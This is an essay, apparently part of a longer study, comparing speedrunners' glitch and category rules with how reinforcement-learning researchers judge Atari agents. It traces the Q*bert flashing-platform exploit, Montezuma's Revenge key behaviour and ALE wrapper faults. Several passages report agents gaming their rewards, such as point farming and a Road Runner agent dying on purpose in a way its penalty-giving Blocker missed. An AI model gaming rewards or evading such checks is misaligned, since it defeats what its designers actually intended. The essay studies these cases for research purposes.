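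The view is therefore easiest to defend when someone has stated a goal apart from the score, as the organizers did for NetHack and Samvelyan's team did for StarCraft. It is nearly as easy to defend for a boat race, where almost everyone would name the same goal. It is hard to apply to Asteroids. Skill doesn't distinguish farming from proper play, because hunting small saucers is difficult, and even the boat in the lagoon had to time its circles. A researcher who dismissed an agent's saucer hunting as a failure would have to explain why the same play counted toward human records.

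## The speedrunners' view: declare the rules and keep separate leaderboards

Speedrunners don't agree on the proper way to play a game either, so they keep several leaderboards for the same game. A runner usually records an attempt and submits it to a website, which ranks it against other runs made under the same declared set of rules, called a category.

In *Code is Law*, Hemmingsen (2020) calls speedrunning a metagame, a game that players build on top of another by adding their own goals and rules. Runners don't have to follow the designers' wishes, because they aren't playing the designers' game. The code doesn't supply the rules either. Hemmingsen compares it to physics. Code determines whether a character can pass through a wall, just as gravity determines how high an athlete can jump, but people still have to decide what counts in the competition.

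Speedrunners generally ban level-select cheat codes, which programmers put into many games on purpose, but welcome glitches that skip just as much of a level. So they don't accept that whatever the program allows is fair. Hemmingsen explains that runners most value subverting the designers' plans, which they can't do by using a shortcut the designers supplied.

### One game, many records

The most basic category is any%, in which the runner reaches the ending by the fastest route the rules allow. The *Rules* of Speed Demos Archive, a site that hosts speedrun videos, allow any% runners to skip whole sections, leave the boundaries of the game world and abuse programming oversights. The site expects runners to use every glitch that saves time. A 100% run must complete the game fully, which usually means collecting every item and finishing every quest or level. In a glitchless run, the runner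 may not use glitches, or at least not the ones that the game's players have agreed to forbid.

The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time, a 1998 adventure game for the Nintendo 64, has all of these and more. The player controls Link, a boy who explores dungeons, grows up and finally fights the villain Ganon. ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Getting Started*, a guide last updated in July 2026, recommends several categories to newcomers and estimates how long a run takes a beginner or intermediate player.

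| Category | What the runner has to do | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Any% | Reach the credits by any permitted route | 5 minutes |
| Defeat Ganon | Beat the final boss instead of jumping straight to the credits | 10 to 25 minutes |
| Nocturne RTA | Finish three temples and learn a certain song, without completing the game | 50 minutes to 1 hour |
| GSR | Follow something like an early any% route, without certain powerful glitches | 1 hour 30 minutes |
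| Glitchless AMQ | Complete all the main quests without the banned techniques | Over 4 hours |

Speedrunners keep separate leaderboards for different sets of rules, so a five-minute run and a four-hour run of Ocarina of Time can both be excellent, and nobody has to decide which is the right way to play.

Most of these categories exist because somebody found a glitch that made an older kind of run obsolete. According to Hemmingsen, a "wrong warp", which sends Link to an unintended place, cut the any% record from 46 minutes to 21. Players who missed running the longer route created a category that banned wrong warps and a group of item glitches. It has been renamed twice and is now called GSR.

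In late 2019, *Ocarina of Time* runners learned to use another glitch, called stale reference manipulation, which makes the game keep using a memory address after the object stored there is gone. It let them make the console run instructions they chose, including a jump to the credits. Crombie (2020) reported in *Ocarina of Time Beaten in Under 10 Minutes* that the any% record soon fell from 17 minutes to under 10. Scott (2024) reported in *Pure Luck (and Glitch Hunting) Shaves Minutes off the Most Competitive Ocarina* that it was 3 minutes and 51 seconds by February 2024. By then, the older method had its own category, which bans the new glitch and requires the runner to defeat Ganon. Scott calls it the most competitive Ocarina category, with 1,135 recorded runners.

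With separate leaderboards, a new glitch can be legal on one and banned on another, and nobody loses a record. Daniel Baamonde, a leading runner known as dannyb, told Digital Trends that any% is the only main Ocarina leaderboard that lets players run their own code. Hemmingsen compares separate leaderboards to swimming events. When the front crawl proved faster than the breaststroke, officials kept the crawl in freestyle races and gave the breaststroke its own event.

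Naming the categories also caused some trouble. TASVideos, another speedrunning site, used to label its most heavily glitched runs "glitched" and treat the conventional ones as any%. But any% means the fastest possible completion, so the label was on the wrong runs. Noxxa explains in the forum thread *"glitched" label vs. "no x glitch" label* that the site dropped the word. A conventional run can instead be labeled with the name of the glitch it avoids, which is much more informative.

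### Game bugs yes, emulator bugs no

TASVideos publishes tool-assisted speedruns. A player makes such a run in an emulator, slowing the game down to single frames and redoing any moment that goes wrong. The result is a file of button presses that other people can replay with the same emulator and the same copy of the game.

TASVideos currently lets authors use bugs in the game itself. They may even choose an old release because it contains a glitch that the developers later patched. But they may not use techniques that work only because of emulation bugs. If a published run relies on such a bug, a slower run without it will replace it.

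The reason has changed slightly over the years. Under the site's first rules, a movie was supposed to look as if someone could have played it on authentic hardware, because this made it more familiar to the audience. The rules in force until November 2021 stated a more ambitious goal, to show "what could theoretically be done on a real console", which excludes emulator bugs.

Authors must use approved emulators with settings that match the console as closely as possible. They also need a good dump, meaning an accurate copy of the cartridge's data, because a damaged or altered copy can contain glitches that the real game never had. An author who wants to start with unusual memory contents at power-on has to prove that they can occur on a real console.

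Under the pre-2021 rules, authors who suspected an emulator bug were to try the trick on a real console or on a different, preferably more accurate, emulator. Doing this by hand on a console is rarely practical when a trick needs the right button on one exact frame, so console verification replays the recorded inputs on real hardware.

A TASVideos guide describes the procedure. First, a script plays the run in the emulator and converts its inputs to a format suited to the console. A replay device, usually a small circuit board, plugs into the controller port and supplies the next input each time the console reads the controller. Keeping the device and the game in sync is difficult because emulators usually store one input per frame, but a game may read the controller several times in a frame or not at all. A single misplaced input can ruin the rest of the run.

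Nintendo 64 runs are especially hard to verify on the console because emulators imitate its slowdowns poorly. Super Mario 64 is an exception, since it reads the controller once per pass through its main loop, however long the pass takes. Hobbyists have also replayed runs successfully on the Atari 2600. TASVideos marks verified runs but doesn't require verification.

### What a failed replay proves

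A successful replay is strong evidence that a trick works on real hardware, but a failure is much harder to interpret. In *Console De-Verified*, a forum thread started by an emulator programmer, Alyosha collects runs that worked in the emulator but then went wrong on the console.

In Wario Land II, a Game Boy game, the character finished a level in the emulator by going out of bounds, but on real hardware the replay broke down there. Alyosha traced the problem to the game reading video memory at the exact moment the hardware releases it, which the emulator handled incorrectly. A few otherwise irrelevant button presses avoided the bad timing, so the route itself may be valid, even though it seems like the kind of trick the rule forbids.

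Other failures did not involve a trick. In The Legend of Zelda: Oracle of Seasons, Link walked across a pit in the emulator but fell into it on the console because the two started with different values in memory. Alyosha blamed a failure in a game called The Humans on the script that converted the inputs. In one Japanese Game Boy game, the character failed to finish a level in the emulator but finished it on the console.

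In that last case, a second emulator had agreed with the first to the exact cycle, and both were wrong. So agreement between two emulators is weaker evidence than the old advice implied, and a failed console replay doesn't prove that the emulator caused a glitch. Both points matter for the attempts to reproduce the Q*bert glitch.

One forum member complained that the site treats the emulator as the highest authority, since a run can remain valid after failing on a console. Another member, RetroEdit, replied that the rule forbids exploiting emulation bugs but allows imperfect emulators, and that a judge has to decide whether an inaccuracy is serious enough for rejection. That reading is reasonable, but it makes even this fairly technical rule depend on someone's judgment.

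### Other ideas of a fair machine

Speed Demos Archive hosts runs that people play in real time. It generally refuses runs recorded on unofficial emulators, mostly because an emulator makes it easy to record a run frame by frame and pass it off as live play. Emulators can also show the player values in the game's memory that a console would hide. The site also mentions accuracy, but its concern is small timing differences that spoil comparisons, not false glitches. It accepts runs on some official emulators, such as Nintendo's Virtual Console, and puts those runs in separate categories if the differences are large.

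The Zelda community is more relaxed about emulators. ZeldaSpeedRuns accepts Ocarina runs from approved emulators unless the time is within 10 percent of the world record. But its *Leaderboard Rules* ban physical manipulation of the console, including the "crooked cart", in which a player tilts the cartridge in its slot to make the game malfunction. This happens on a real Nintendo 64 with a real copy of the game, so a rule that required only original hardware would allow it. Runners exclude it because the player interferes with the machine instead of playing through the controller.

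Calling something an emulator bug requires choosing which machine is the standard, and official emulators make that choice harder. Zelda Dungeon's *Ocarina of Time Speedrun Gets a Route Refresh for First Time* reports that many Ocarina runners use the Virtual Console, Nintendo's official emulator on the Wii, because the way it emulates the game makes a vital version of the memory glitch possible. If the Nintendo 64 were the standard, a glitch that worked only on the Virtual Console would be an emulator bug. But runners treat the Wii as one more machine on which Nintendo sold the game, and TASVideos also permits runs that use the Virtual Console.

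### 237 glitches in four Mario games

TASVideos separates game bugs from emulator bugs by their cause. If "glitch" were also defined by cause, a glitchless run would be one that uses no programming errors. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) was written to compare glitches with bugs in ordinary software, but it also provides a way to test this definition.

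The researchers took 237 glitches in Super Mario Bros., Super Mario Bros. 3, Super Mario World and Super Mario 64 from a fan-run encyclopedia. They tried to match each one to an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalog of the programming mistakes behind software faults. One researcher classified the glitches in the first three games and another classified those in Super Mario 64, then the whole team discussed the results until everyone agreed. They reproduced all but three of the glitches in the older games themselves, but relied on other people's videos for Super Mario 64 because they weren't skilled enough to perform its glitches.

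The wall jump in Super Mario Bros. illustrates their reasoning. When Mario runs into a wall, he sinks slightly into it before the game pushes him out. The game checks whether he is standing on something, and can therefore jump, before it pushes him out. For one frame his foot can rest on a brick inside the wall, so he can jump again. The researchers classified this as two steps happening in the wrong order.

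The largest group, 45 percent of the glitches, involved timing or leftover information about the game's state. Half of the glitches in Super Mario Bros. were more basic mistakes with numbers and memory. For example, the life counter overflows, so a player with 128 lives who loses one gets a game over. In Super Mario 64, a far larger program, such mistakes made up only 5 percent of the glitches.

For 58 glitches, about a quarter of the total, the catalog had no suitable entry, and Forward and colleagues proposed seven new types.

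| New type of weakness | Glitches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bad boundary definition | 20 | Mario jumps from a boundary wall onto a castle roof that should be out of reach |
| Correct but surprising behavior | 14 | Mario collects unlimited coins by destroying an enemy's fire |
| Entity limit | 9 | The game has no room for another object, so an enemy is invisible |
| State exit too early | 5 | Mario gets off a shell at once, and the level's music restarts |
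| Incorrectly shared behavior | 5 | A flying bullet acts as a lift |
| Improper correction of illegal state | 3 | The game pushes Mario out of a wall on the wrong side |
| Failure to appropriately recheck a condition | 2 | A growing vine stops when it leaves the screen |

The fourteen cases of "correct but surprising behavior" are a problem for a definition by cause. Players listed them as glitches, but the researchers thought the game was probably doing the right thing. One of them, the unlimited coins, looks like a point-farming loop. In another, Mario enters a pipe too early in a level that scrolls by itself and loses a life only after he has gone in. The researchers agreed on what happened on the screen but hesitated over whether anything was wrong. They first classified the case as both a programming weakness and correct behavior, then settled on correct behavior.

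They also classified the glitches without reading the games' code, although reconstructed versions are available online. The causes they give are educated guesses based on what the glitches look like, and they concede that they can't know whether some of the behavior was intended. Still, they found a likely weakness behind 94 percent of the glitches on the list, so a programming error is a good clue that players will call something a glitch.

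Glitchless rules can allow a technique that the developers seem to have considered a mistake. In Ocarina of Time, Link can crouch behind his shield and stab. According to Zelda Dungeon's *Power Crouch Stab*, the programmers gave his other attacks their own damage values but left this one without a value. The stab therefore copies the strength of the last ordinary attack, even one made with a different weapon. In the sequel, Majora's Mask, the quirk appears only in the Japanese versions, according to ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Power Crouch Stab*. This suggests that Nintendo regarded it as a mistake and fixed it. Ocarina players nevertheless allowed the technique in glitchless runs.

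### A list or a judge

No definition settles every case, so players have written lists of allowed and banned techniques. When ZeldaSpeedRuns added a glitchless leaderboard, its moderators admitted in the announcement (*All Dungeons and Glitchless added to Ocarina of Time leaderboards*) that a solid set of rules was "incredibly difficult" to write, and they borrowed one that Japanese players had used for some time. The rules on the site's *Ocarina of Time* leaderboard, where the runs date from 2013 to 2018, came from a vote among players. They allow 16 techniques and ban 30, and a questionable technique that isn't listed is "probably banned". For example, Link may attack through a wall but may not walk through one, except through the back of one particular door.

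Then someone found a trick that the list didn't clearly allow or ban. While Link is a child, a locked gate in a desert fortress blocks his way. A player called Rosewater worked out that a bomb could launch him off a high platform and a midair sword slash would carry him over the gate, saving four to five minutes. Players at first thought the trick was possible only in a tool-assisted run. When Baamonde, who held the glitchless record, did it by hand, they had to decide whether it was legal.

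Both parts of the jump were on the list of allowed techniques, but together they produced a large skip of the kind that many players had come to the category to avoid. Makai, who held second place, told Kotaku that Japanese players define a glitch "by both techniques and results", while Western players consider only the technique. Most of the existing bans named a technique, but some named a result, such as rescuing a group of imprisoned carpenters as a child. Community leaders also circulated two definitions of "out of bounds", one covering any place where Link was never meant to be and the other covering only places beyond the normal limits of the map.

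Baamonde at first feared that the argument would break up the community but came to favor two sets of rules. Glitchless running now has two versions. In one, "basically anything goes" as long as the runner doesn't perform a glitch. The other has tighter restrictions and requires runners to complete all the main quests.

Ricksand, in *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly*, finds this way of making rules unsatisfactory. If a vote is the only reason for a ban, the same run can set a record one year and be invalid the next, and nobody can explain why the new rule is better. He proposes a principle instead: a glitchless run may use any mechanic that doesn't contradict what is true in the game's fictional world. A player may have Link ride an explosion over a gate, because explosions push people in his world, but may not use an invincibility code, because nothing in the story makes Link invincible.

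The principle gives a clear answer about the bomb, but Ricksand is less sure about the sword slash that gives Link extra distance in midair, since the weight of the sword might pull him along. He also concedes that the principle offers no guidance for abstract games, a serious limitation for anyone studying Atari agents. Nobody can say what is physically possible in the world of Breakout. Q*bert has characters and a pyramid, but its world has too little detail to establish what should happen when a snake follows someone over the edge.

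In TASVideos's glitchless category, the author must avoid "all known glitches". The community defines these separately for each game, and TASVideos doesn't attempt a general definition. An author should leave out anything that feels like a glitch, or ask a judge.

### What researchers can borrow

Researchers could declare their rules before training, including whether agents may exploit known bugs, how long an episode lasts and which version of the game they will use. If they later found a bug, they could report scores with and without it.

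Speedrunners also have an answer to point farming. In a run played for time, a loop that delays the ending only hurts the player. For runs that aim for a high score, TASVideos bans infinite scoring loops that delay completion, and its older rules gave farming extra lives and dying as an example. Nobody needs to argue about the game's purpose to apply this rule. Under it, the agent that kept dying to replay the first level of Road Runner would have no valid score.

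Input logs are just as useful. TASVideos rejects any run that its judges can't reproduce, however convincing the video. Researchers could save an agent's actions in the same way, along with the game file, emulator version and starting state. With sticky actions, the log has to record the actions the game received rather than the ones the agent chose. Other people could then investigate a strange score without retraining the agent.

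An agent's log might qualify as a tool-assisted speedrun. The TASVideos movie rules contain no clause on runs made by AI. Under the general rules, a run aimed at speed would have to start at power-on, reach a suitable ending, replay correctly in an approved emulator and at least match every known record. Speed Demos Archive would be a poor place to submit one because it bans scripts and macros that automate play in PC games.

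The comparison fails because an agent that learns only from reward can't read the rules. Someone who enters a glitchless category knows which tricks are banned and can ask a judge about a doubtful one, but the agent isn't told which category it is in. To keep it glitchless, researchers must write code that detects the forbidden behavior and blocks or penalizes it. Such code can miss cases, as when the Road Runner agent found a way of dying that its Blocker failed to recognize. Telling a person to avoid whatever "feels like a glitch" is useful advice, but it doesn't give researchers a penalty to subtract from an agent's score.

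Lists of known glitches also help least when an agent discovers something new. Ocarina players have had decades to catalog the game's glitches and still had no rule for the jump over the gate, and an obscure Atari game may have no list at all.

A speedrunning leaderboard shows each runner's best attempt. Hemmingsen cites a Super Mario Bros. runner, darbian, who estimated that he finished fewer than 2 percent of his 14,000 runs. None of the failures count against his record. Researchers, however, usually report an agent's average over many episodes, because they want to know how well it plays in general. A glitch that works one time in fifty could give a speedrunner a record but barely change an agent's average, unless it earns an enormous number of points.

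Researchers can still sort an agent's run into a category after training, and any% would accurately describe a score earned through a glitch. But that run doesn't show how the agent would have done without the glitch. A speedrunner who loses a trick to a new rule can go back to the old route, having practiced it for years. An agent that found the glitch early may never have learned another way to play, so the researchers would have to block the glitch and train it again.

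## Does the behavior belong to the game or to the emulator?

Speedrunners welcome many glitches, but TASVideos bans tricks that work only because an emulator is inaccurate. Where a glitch comes from matters less to someone who judges play by the game's purpose, because an agent that stops finishing pyramids has failed whether the bug is in the game or the emulator. But anyone who accepts whatever the program allows must first decide whether the emulator is part of the program.

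People can test whether a behavior comes from the game or the emulator, because the original consoles still exist and run the same games. But this can be hard to do, as with the flashing platforms in Q*bert.

### Nearly a million points on a finished pyramid

In one of the three long Q*bert training runs by Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the agent completed the first level and then kept hopping from platform to platform, apparently at random. The second round should have started, but the platforms blinked and the score climbed to close to a million points. The game ended only at the time limit of 25,000 steps, or just under 28 minutes of play if each step covered four frames.

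The trained network couldn't do this reliably. It played 30 games, each beginning with a random wait of up to 30 actions, and scored low in 22 of them. If the scores within each group were similar, the reported mean of 263,242 and standard deviation of 433,050 imply that the eight successful games averaged roughly 970,000 to 980,000 points and the others only a few thousand.

The network always chose the action it rated highest, so the length of the wait probably decided whether the glitch appeared. Q*bert isn't usually so sensitive to the wait. Three networks that the researchers saved earlier in training each earned the same score in all 30 of its games.

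Chrabaszcz and colleagues called this an "in-game bug" of unknown cause. Their evidence was a video and a set of scores from an emulator, and both would look the same if the bug were in the emulator.

### A player tries it on a console

Players noticed this gap as soon as the news appeared in February 2018. In the forum thread that LS650 started, a player called Atariboy thought faulty emulation was more likely than an agent triggering something nobody had ever seen. In mckafka99's thread, R.Cade reported that he had tried to move after completing the level and couldn't.

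Another player suggested that the trick might require pushing the joystick in two opposite directions at once, which is possible in software but not with a normal joystick. This is very unlikely. Farama Foundation's *Environments* lists the 18 actions that ALE offers an agent, and they include diagonals but none that combines left with right or up with down.

The best evidence came a month later from a player called gsampson35, who said he had filmed himself triggering the glitch on his own console. He followed the agent's moves to the end of the level, paused for a split second and then moved. After that, he could hop only along the bottom two rows.

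If his account is right, neither the Stella emulator nor the researchers' wrapper can be the cause, because he used neither. Anyone with a console and a cartridge can try the recipe to check that his video isn't fake. The Atari Compendium entry on the glitch, which credits a Glen Sampson among others, adds details that people could hardly have learned without triggering it. Q*bert can climb higher by jumping while his square is blue, and he can return to the normal game by jumping on the remaining disc at the lower left. If he reaches the top, a black Coily appears among garbled graphics and the round resets.

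FujiSkunk's memories of playing the game years earlier are weaker evidence, but still useful. He recalled triggering the same bug by tugging on the joystick while the game was adding up the end-of-level bonus, and he was fairly sure that Coily had to be on the pyramid. He had just watched the agent's video, so he may have remembered more of a resemblance than there was. But he named the right moment almost four weeks before gsampson35 reported his success, and gsampson35's method depends on moving at that moment. A player called Mr SQL also remembered seeing the flashing state once on a real console, but his account adds little because he didn't know how he had caused it.

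Warren Davis, who had worked on the arcade version of Q*bert, is the best-known witness, but his evidence is the weakest. He told the BBC that the behavior "certainly doesn't look right" and that he wouldn't expect to see it in the arcade game. He also said that he wasn't familiar with the code of the home version. The two versions are different programs on different machines, so the arcade game's behavior can't show whether the home cartridge has a bug.

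The flashing platforms are very probably a game bug, as Chrabaszcz and colleagues said, although they hadn't shown this.

### Why copying the moves failed

But the same Atari Compendium entry also reports that repeating the agent's exact sequence of moves, on a real cartridge or in Stella, makes a red Coily appear. The round then ends and the next one starts normally. Taken alone, this result might suggest that the agent had exploited a fault found only in ALE.

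But the entry later identifies the difference as a slight pause before the first jump after the round ends. The copied moves also failed in the same way on the console and in the emulator, so the failure is not evidence that the two behave differently.

A replay can fail for several reasons unrelated to the emulator's accuracy, most obviously timing. The agent could choose a new action every four frames, which is 15 times a second. Someone who copies its hops from a video can get the order right and still move the joystick a few frames early or late.

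The starting state also affects whether the behavior appears. Even the agent's own network failed in 22 of 30 games when only the opening wait changed. At that rate, five attempts with random waits would all fail about 21 percent of the time, and ten about 4.5 percent. A few failed attempts on a console are therefore weak evidence that the behavior depends on the emulator.

A replay in Stella may also use a different version of the emulator from the agent's. In mckafka99's thread, stephena said that ALE contained an old version of Stella, something like a 3.x release. According to Stella (2024), the emulator's change log, version 6.4 came out in November 2020. A later release fixed a fault that sometimes made Stella treat a game as using PAL, a European television standard, if the letters "PAL" appeared inside a longer word in its file name. So two people with identical game files could have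 run them under different settings just because they named the files differently.

Researchers in 2018 could not be sure of repeating a game exactly in ALE either. The Farama Foundation's change log did not describe ALE as fully deterministic until September 2021.

Even a game's own makers may be unable to reproduce a real bug. Atari Compendium's *BATTLEZONE* describes a glitch in the arcade tank game that gave some players scores in the millions. The game's programmer, Ed Rotberg, recalls that his team knew the glitch was real but could never find or recreate it. Most people investigating an agent's score won't have both the code and the machines, as his team did.

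### A snake in the wrong byte

In July 2020, a player called ChildOfCv posted a possible explanation of the Q*bert glitch in LS650's thread. The game stores a countdown timer for the end-of-level bonus at hexadecimal memory address $D0, immediately after a list of horizontal positions it uses to draw objects coming down the pyramid.

Coily has his own movement counter. When it reaches 7, he chooses his next square, and when it reaches 0, he moves there. At the end of a level, the game sets the counter to 32, which makes him pause. If he has already chosen a square by then, the counter passes 7 a second time, so he chooses again and advances two squares at once.

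The agent finished the level with Q*bert on the bottom row and Coily just above him. ChildOfCv guessed that a double move put Coily in a seventh row, below the pyramid's six. The game would then store Coily's horizontal position one byte past the end of the list, where the bonus timer is. The timer would never reach zero, so the level would never end.

This theory explains why Coily disappears while his sound continues, why the timing has to be so exact, and why FujiSkunk thought Coily had to be present. It also places the error in the cartridge's code, as gsampson35's success suggests. It doesn't obviously explain the black Coily at the top of the pyramid.

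ChildOfCv called this explanation "just a theory" and had not reproduced the glitch while watching the game's memory. The theory is weaker evidence of where the fault lies than the console video, and probably weaker than FujiSkunk's memories, since he at least described something he had seen. But it makes a specific prediction about the contents of one byte, which people can check.

### Games that never end

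A frozen game is as ambiguous as flashing platforms, though it looks more like an emulator fault. Bellemare and colleagues gave ALE an optional frame limit in 2012 because a small number of games might otherwise never end. When Toromanoff and colleagues removed the usual 30-minute limit, they found that BattleZone and sometimes Yars' Revenge got stuck, which they blamed on the emulator. They then ended any game in which the agent went five minutes without a reward. This is a sensible fix, but it works whatever the cause, so it can't show whether the emulator was at fault.

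Pitfall, a jungle treasure hunt, has a very similar symptom with a different explanation. The game gives the player 20 minutes. Sebastian-Griesbach reported in *Pitfall does not terminate after timer runs out* that when the time is up in ALE, the player can't move but the episode continues. With the common episode limit of 30 minutes, an agent spends the last third pressing buttons that do nothing.

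In *Adding timeout termination to PitFall*, Sebastian-Griesbach (2026) found that the wrapper checked only whether the player had lost every life. The cartridge and the emulator both worked correctly, but the wrapper failed to detect that the game had ended when time ran out. He proposed reading the remaining minutes and seconds from the game's memory and ending the episode when both reach zero.

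Something similar may have happened in BattleZone. None of the agent's 18 actions operates the console's Reset or Select switch. If the game is over and needs one of those switches to restart, 20 hours of random joystick movements won't restart it. The fault would then again be in the wrapper, which should have reported that the game had ended. Before testing on a console, one could check the screen and the number of remaining lives to see whether the game is still in progress.

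The freeze in Yars' Revenge could instead be a feature of the cartridge. According to Atari Compendium's *YARS' REVENGE*, the game's programmer, Howard Scott Warshaw, hid his initials in it. If a player shoots a certain enemy in midair and then moves to the right place, the game stops and displays the letters HSWWSH. An agent could conceivably do this by accident. There is no evidence that Toromanoff's agents did, but if they had, the last image before the freeze would show the letters.

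Some games stay frozen until the agent presses a particular button or moves. The Farama Foundation lists eight, including Breakout and Bowling. BattleZone and Yars' Revenge are not on the list, and even if they needed such an input, random button presses would soon have supplied it.

### A blocked last life and a missing million

A fault is easier to locate when someone can compare the same situation in ALE and in the original game. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) introduced Go-Explore, a method that remembers promising situations in a game and returns to them before exploring further. In Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers encountered a bug that prevents an agent on its last life from making progress in ALE. This doesn't happen in the original game, so the fault isn't in the cartridge's code.

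The researchers called it an "ALE bug", which could mean a bug in the emulator or in the wrapper, since ALE contains both. The distinction hardly matters for a comparison with human players, because a person at a console has neither. In one version of their method, they avoided the problem by ending each episode at the first death. This kept the agent from reaching its last life, but also took away the spare lives a human player would have.

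Ecoffet and colleagues also had to deal with a score counter that rolls over at a million. ALE subtracts the old score from the new one, so it recorded the rollover as a loss of about a million points. This affected the paper's main comparison, between the human record of 1.2 million and one version of their agent, which averaged 1,731,645. In a single game with that score, the uncorrected rewards would have added up to only 731,645, well short of the record.

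The error grows with the agent's skill. When the researchers removed the time limit, one agent frequently scored more than 40 million in a game equivalent to about 58 hours of play. Without the correction, ALE would have reported less than a million, however long the agent played. The subtraction is part of the wrapper, so a more accurate emulator would not have fixed the error.

Toromanoff and colleagues found the same fault in Video Pinball and Defender. They saw no other reward below −1,000 in the 61 games they tested, so they suggested treating a much larger loss as a rollover and ignoring it. Adding the missing million back is slightly better because it keeps the points the agent earned in that step.

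An agent can keep learning well despite this fault. When researchers keep only the sign of each reward, the agent receives the loss of a million points as −1, the same as any other loss. This may be why Toromanoff's Asterix agent played almost perfectly while its recorded scores made no sense.

Atari Compendium says Q*bert's score counter rolls over at 100,000. By the same arithmetic, if ALE had simply subtracted scores across that rollover, it could never have recorded a game above 100,000, but eight games came close to a million. Either the limit is wrong, or ALE read an extra digit or corrected for the rollover. This doesn't affect the evidence that the glitch works on a console, but a player there might see a much lower number than the agent's score.

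### Which test to run first

These cases suggest starting with the cheapest test and changing one layer at a time.

| Test | If the behavior recurs | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the input log in the original setup | Other people can investigate it; a mismatch between rewards and the on-screen score points to the wrapper | The log is incomplete or the setup isn't deterministic |
| Replay it in a different emulator | An emulator bug is less likely, though two emulators can share a mistake | Suspect timing and settings as well as the emulator |
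| Try it on a console | The cartridge is responsible | Weak evidence, unless the inputs and starting state match exactly |
| Read the code and watch the memory | The investigator can find the mechanism | The proposed mechanism is probably wrong |

In ALE, researchers can save a copy of the game's whole state, including the random number generator, along with the input log. A copy made a few seconds before the strange behavior would let other people replay the log from there instead of playing through the level each time. Pictures help too. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* prints the five frames that lead up to its bug in Montezuma's Revenge, but the frames don't record what the agent pressed.

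Before testing the behavior in a second emulator, an investigator should check whether players already know about it. NESdev's *Game Bugs* lists Nintendo games that look wrong on real consoles, and advises emulator developers to consult it before looking for a fault in their own work. Atari Compendium's lists can serve a similar purpose for Atari games. If the behavior disappears in the second emulator, the investigator should vary the timing by a few frames before blaming the first emulator.

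An investigator who tries to reproduce the behavior on a real Atari 2600 should note the model, because the consoles aren't all identical. Redkey, in *Comment on Kool-Aid Man (1983) for the Atari 2600*, describes a change to the graphics chip in some later models that can make that game's hero bounce around as if enemies were hitting him. This is only a forum comment, but if it is right, a game can malfunction on one genuine Atari and run normally on another.

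**Reading the code** usually takes the most skill, so it comes last, but sometimes it is the quickest test. In Pitfall, the complaint was that the episode didn't end. Only the wrapper determines when an episode ends, and its check for the end of the game is a few lines long. Reading a cartridge's machine code is much harder, but an investigator can often test a theory by watching the memory instead.

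Researchers can test ChildOfCv's theory about Q*bert in ALE, which lets them read all 128 bytes of the game's memory. Address $D0 is byte 80, counting from zero. If the theory is right, that byte will hold Coily's horizontal position while the platforms flash, instead of counting down to zero. Researchers can also change the byte during play, and the game should soon overwrite their number with Coily's position.

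## Is it a bug in the game or a feature nobody knew?

Even after researchers trace a behavior to the code on the game's cartridge, they may not know whether it is a bug. The programmers may have intended it, and the researchers may not know the game well enough to tell.

Researchers have handled this question in very different ways in Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 treasure-hunting game. Ecoffet and colleagues could attribute the last-life bug and the score rollover to ALE, but three other behaviors are harder to judge. In the first, a key comes back after the player has taken it. Researchers initially attributed this to the emulator, then accepted it as a feature and let agents use it. In the second, the player stays in a treasure room forever, and researchers discarded the games in which this happened. In the third, a platform takes the player's key and awards points for it, and researchers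 stopped any search path that used it.

### Keys, doors and gems

According to *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), Montezuma's Revenge has three levels, each with 24 rooms arranged in a pyramid. In the first room, the player climbs ladders, dodges a creature and picks up a key, then goes back to open one of two doors. Salimans and Chen (2018) report in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* that an agent choosing random actions earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. Because rewards are so hard to reach by accident, the game is a popular test of how well agents explore.

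Level one contains four keys. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) explains that the player has to collect three of them, save two until near the end, and visit at least 15 rooms. The last room is a treasure room, where gems worth 1,000 points each appear until the player falls through the floor to the next level. *Go-Explore* (2019), the first paper by Ecoffet's team on its exploration method, notes that every level after the third is nearly identical to the third. A good enough agent can therefore keep scoring indefinitely.

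### The key that comes back

In July 2018, OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* presented an agent that had scored 74,500 points, more than any earlier agent. Tim Salimans and Richard Chen had recorded themselves playing one game, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. They started the agent near the end of this recording. Once it matched their score from there in at least 20 percent of its attempts, they moved the starting point a little earlier. They repeated this until the agent could play from the beginning.

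"Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration" describes an agent that was rewarded for points rather than for copying the researchers' demonstration, so it could play differently. The demonstration scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes, and the agent beat that score in about 12. Four minutes and 25 seconds into the video of the agent's game, a key reappeared, which the researchers hadn't known could happen, and the agent used it to take a different route.

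In the notes to their code, *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration*, Salimans and Chen wrote that the agent exploited "a flaw in the emulator" to make the key reappear. In their paper that December, they described the same key reappearing at the same minute as "a feature of the game that was unknown to us", without explaining the change.

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list that Krakovna started, still attributes the key's return to a flaw in the emulator, though it adds in parentheses that the return may be intentional. It also repeats the doubtful story about extra lives in Q*bert. The list is useful for finding cases, but its entries often preserve the first explanation somebody gave.

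Salimans and Chen's surprise was poor evidence of either a bug or an unknown feature. They described themselves as novice players, and many ordinary features surprise novices.

Zakaria Mhammedi and James Cohan of Google Research give a better argument in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*. They call the key's return a feature because certain levels can't be finished without using the first room's key several times. Anyone can check this by counting the keys and locked doors, whatever they expected to happen. An emulator flaw is also very unlikely, because if the key came back only under emulation, everyone with a real cartridge would have got stuck at the same point.

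Mhammedi and Cohan don't say which levels they mean, and they cite neither the game's manual nor its programmers. Level one doesn't support their argument, since it has four keys and the player needs only three.

A released game can also leave the player with no way past an obstacle. *Deriving and Evaluating a Detailed Taxonomy of Game Bugs* (2023) gives an example from Faxanadu, where the player wins items that clear certain obstacles and disappear after use. If the player leaves the screen, the obstacle returns but the items don't. The taxonomy classifies this as a bug, so a key that failed to return on a level that needed it would probably be one too.

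The argument also doesn't prove that the programmers planned the key's return from the start. They could have noticed it by accident and then designed later levels around it, much as Capcom kept combos in Street Fighter II. It would still have been a feature by the time they sold the game.

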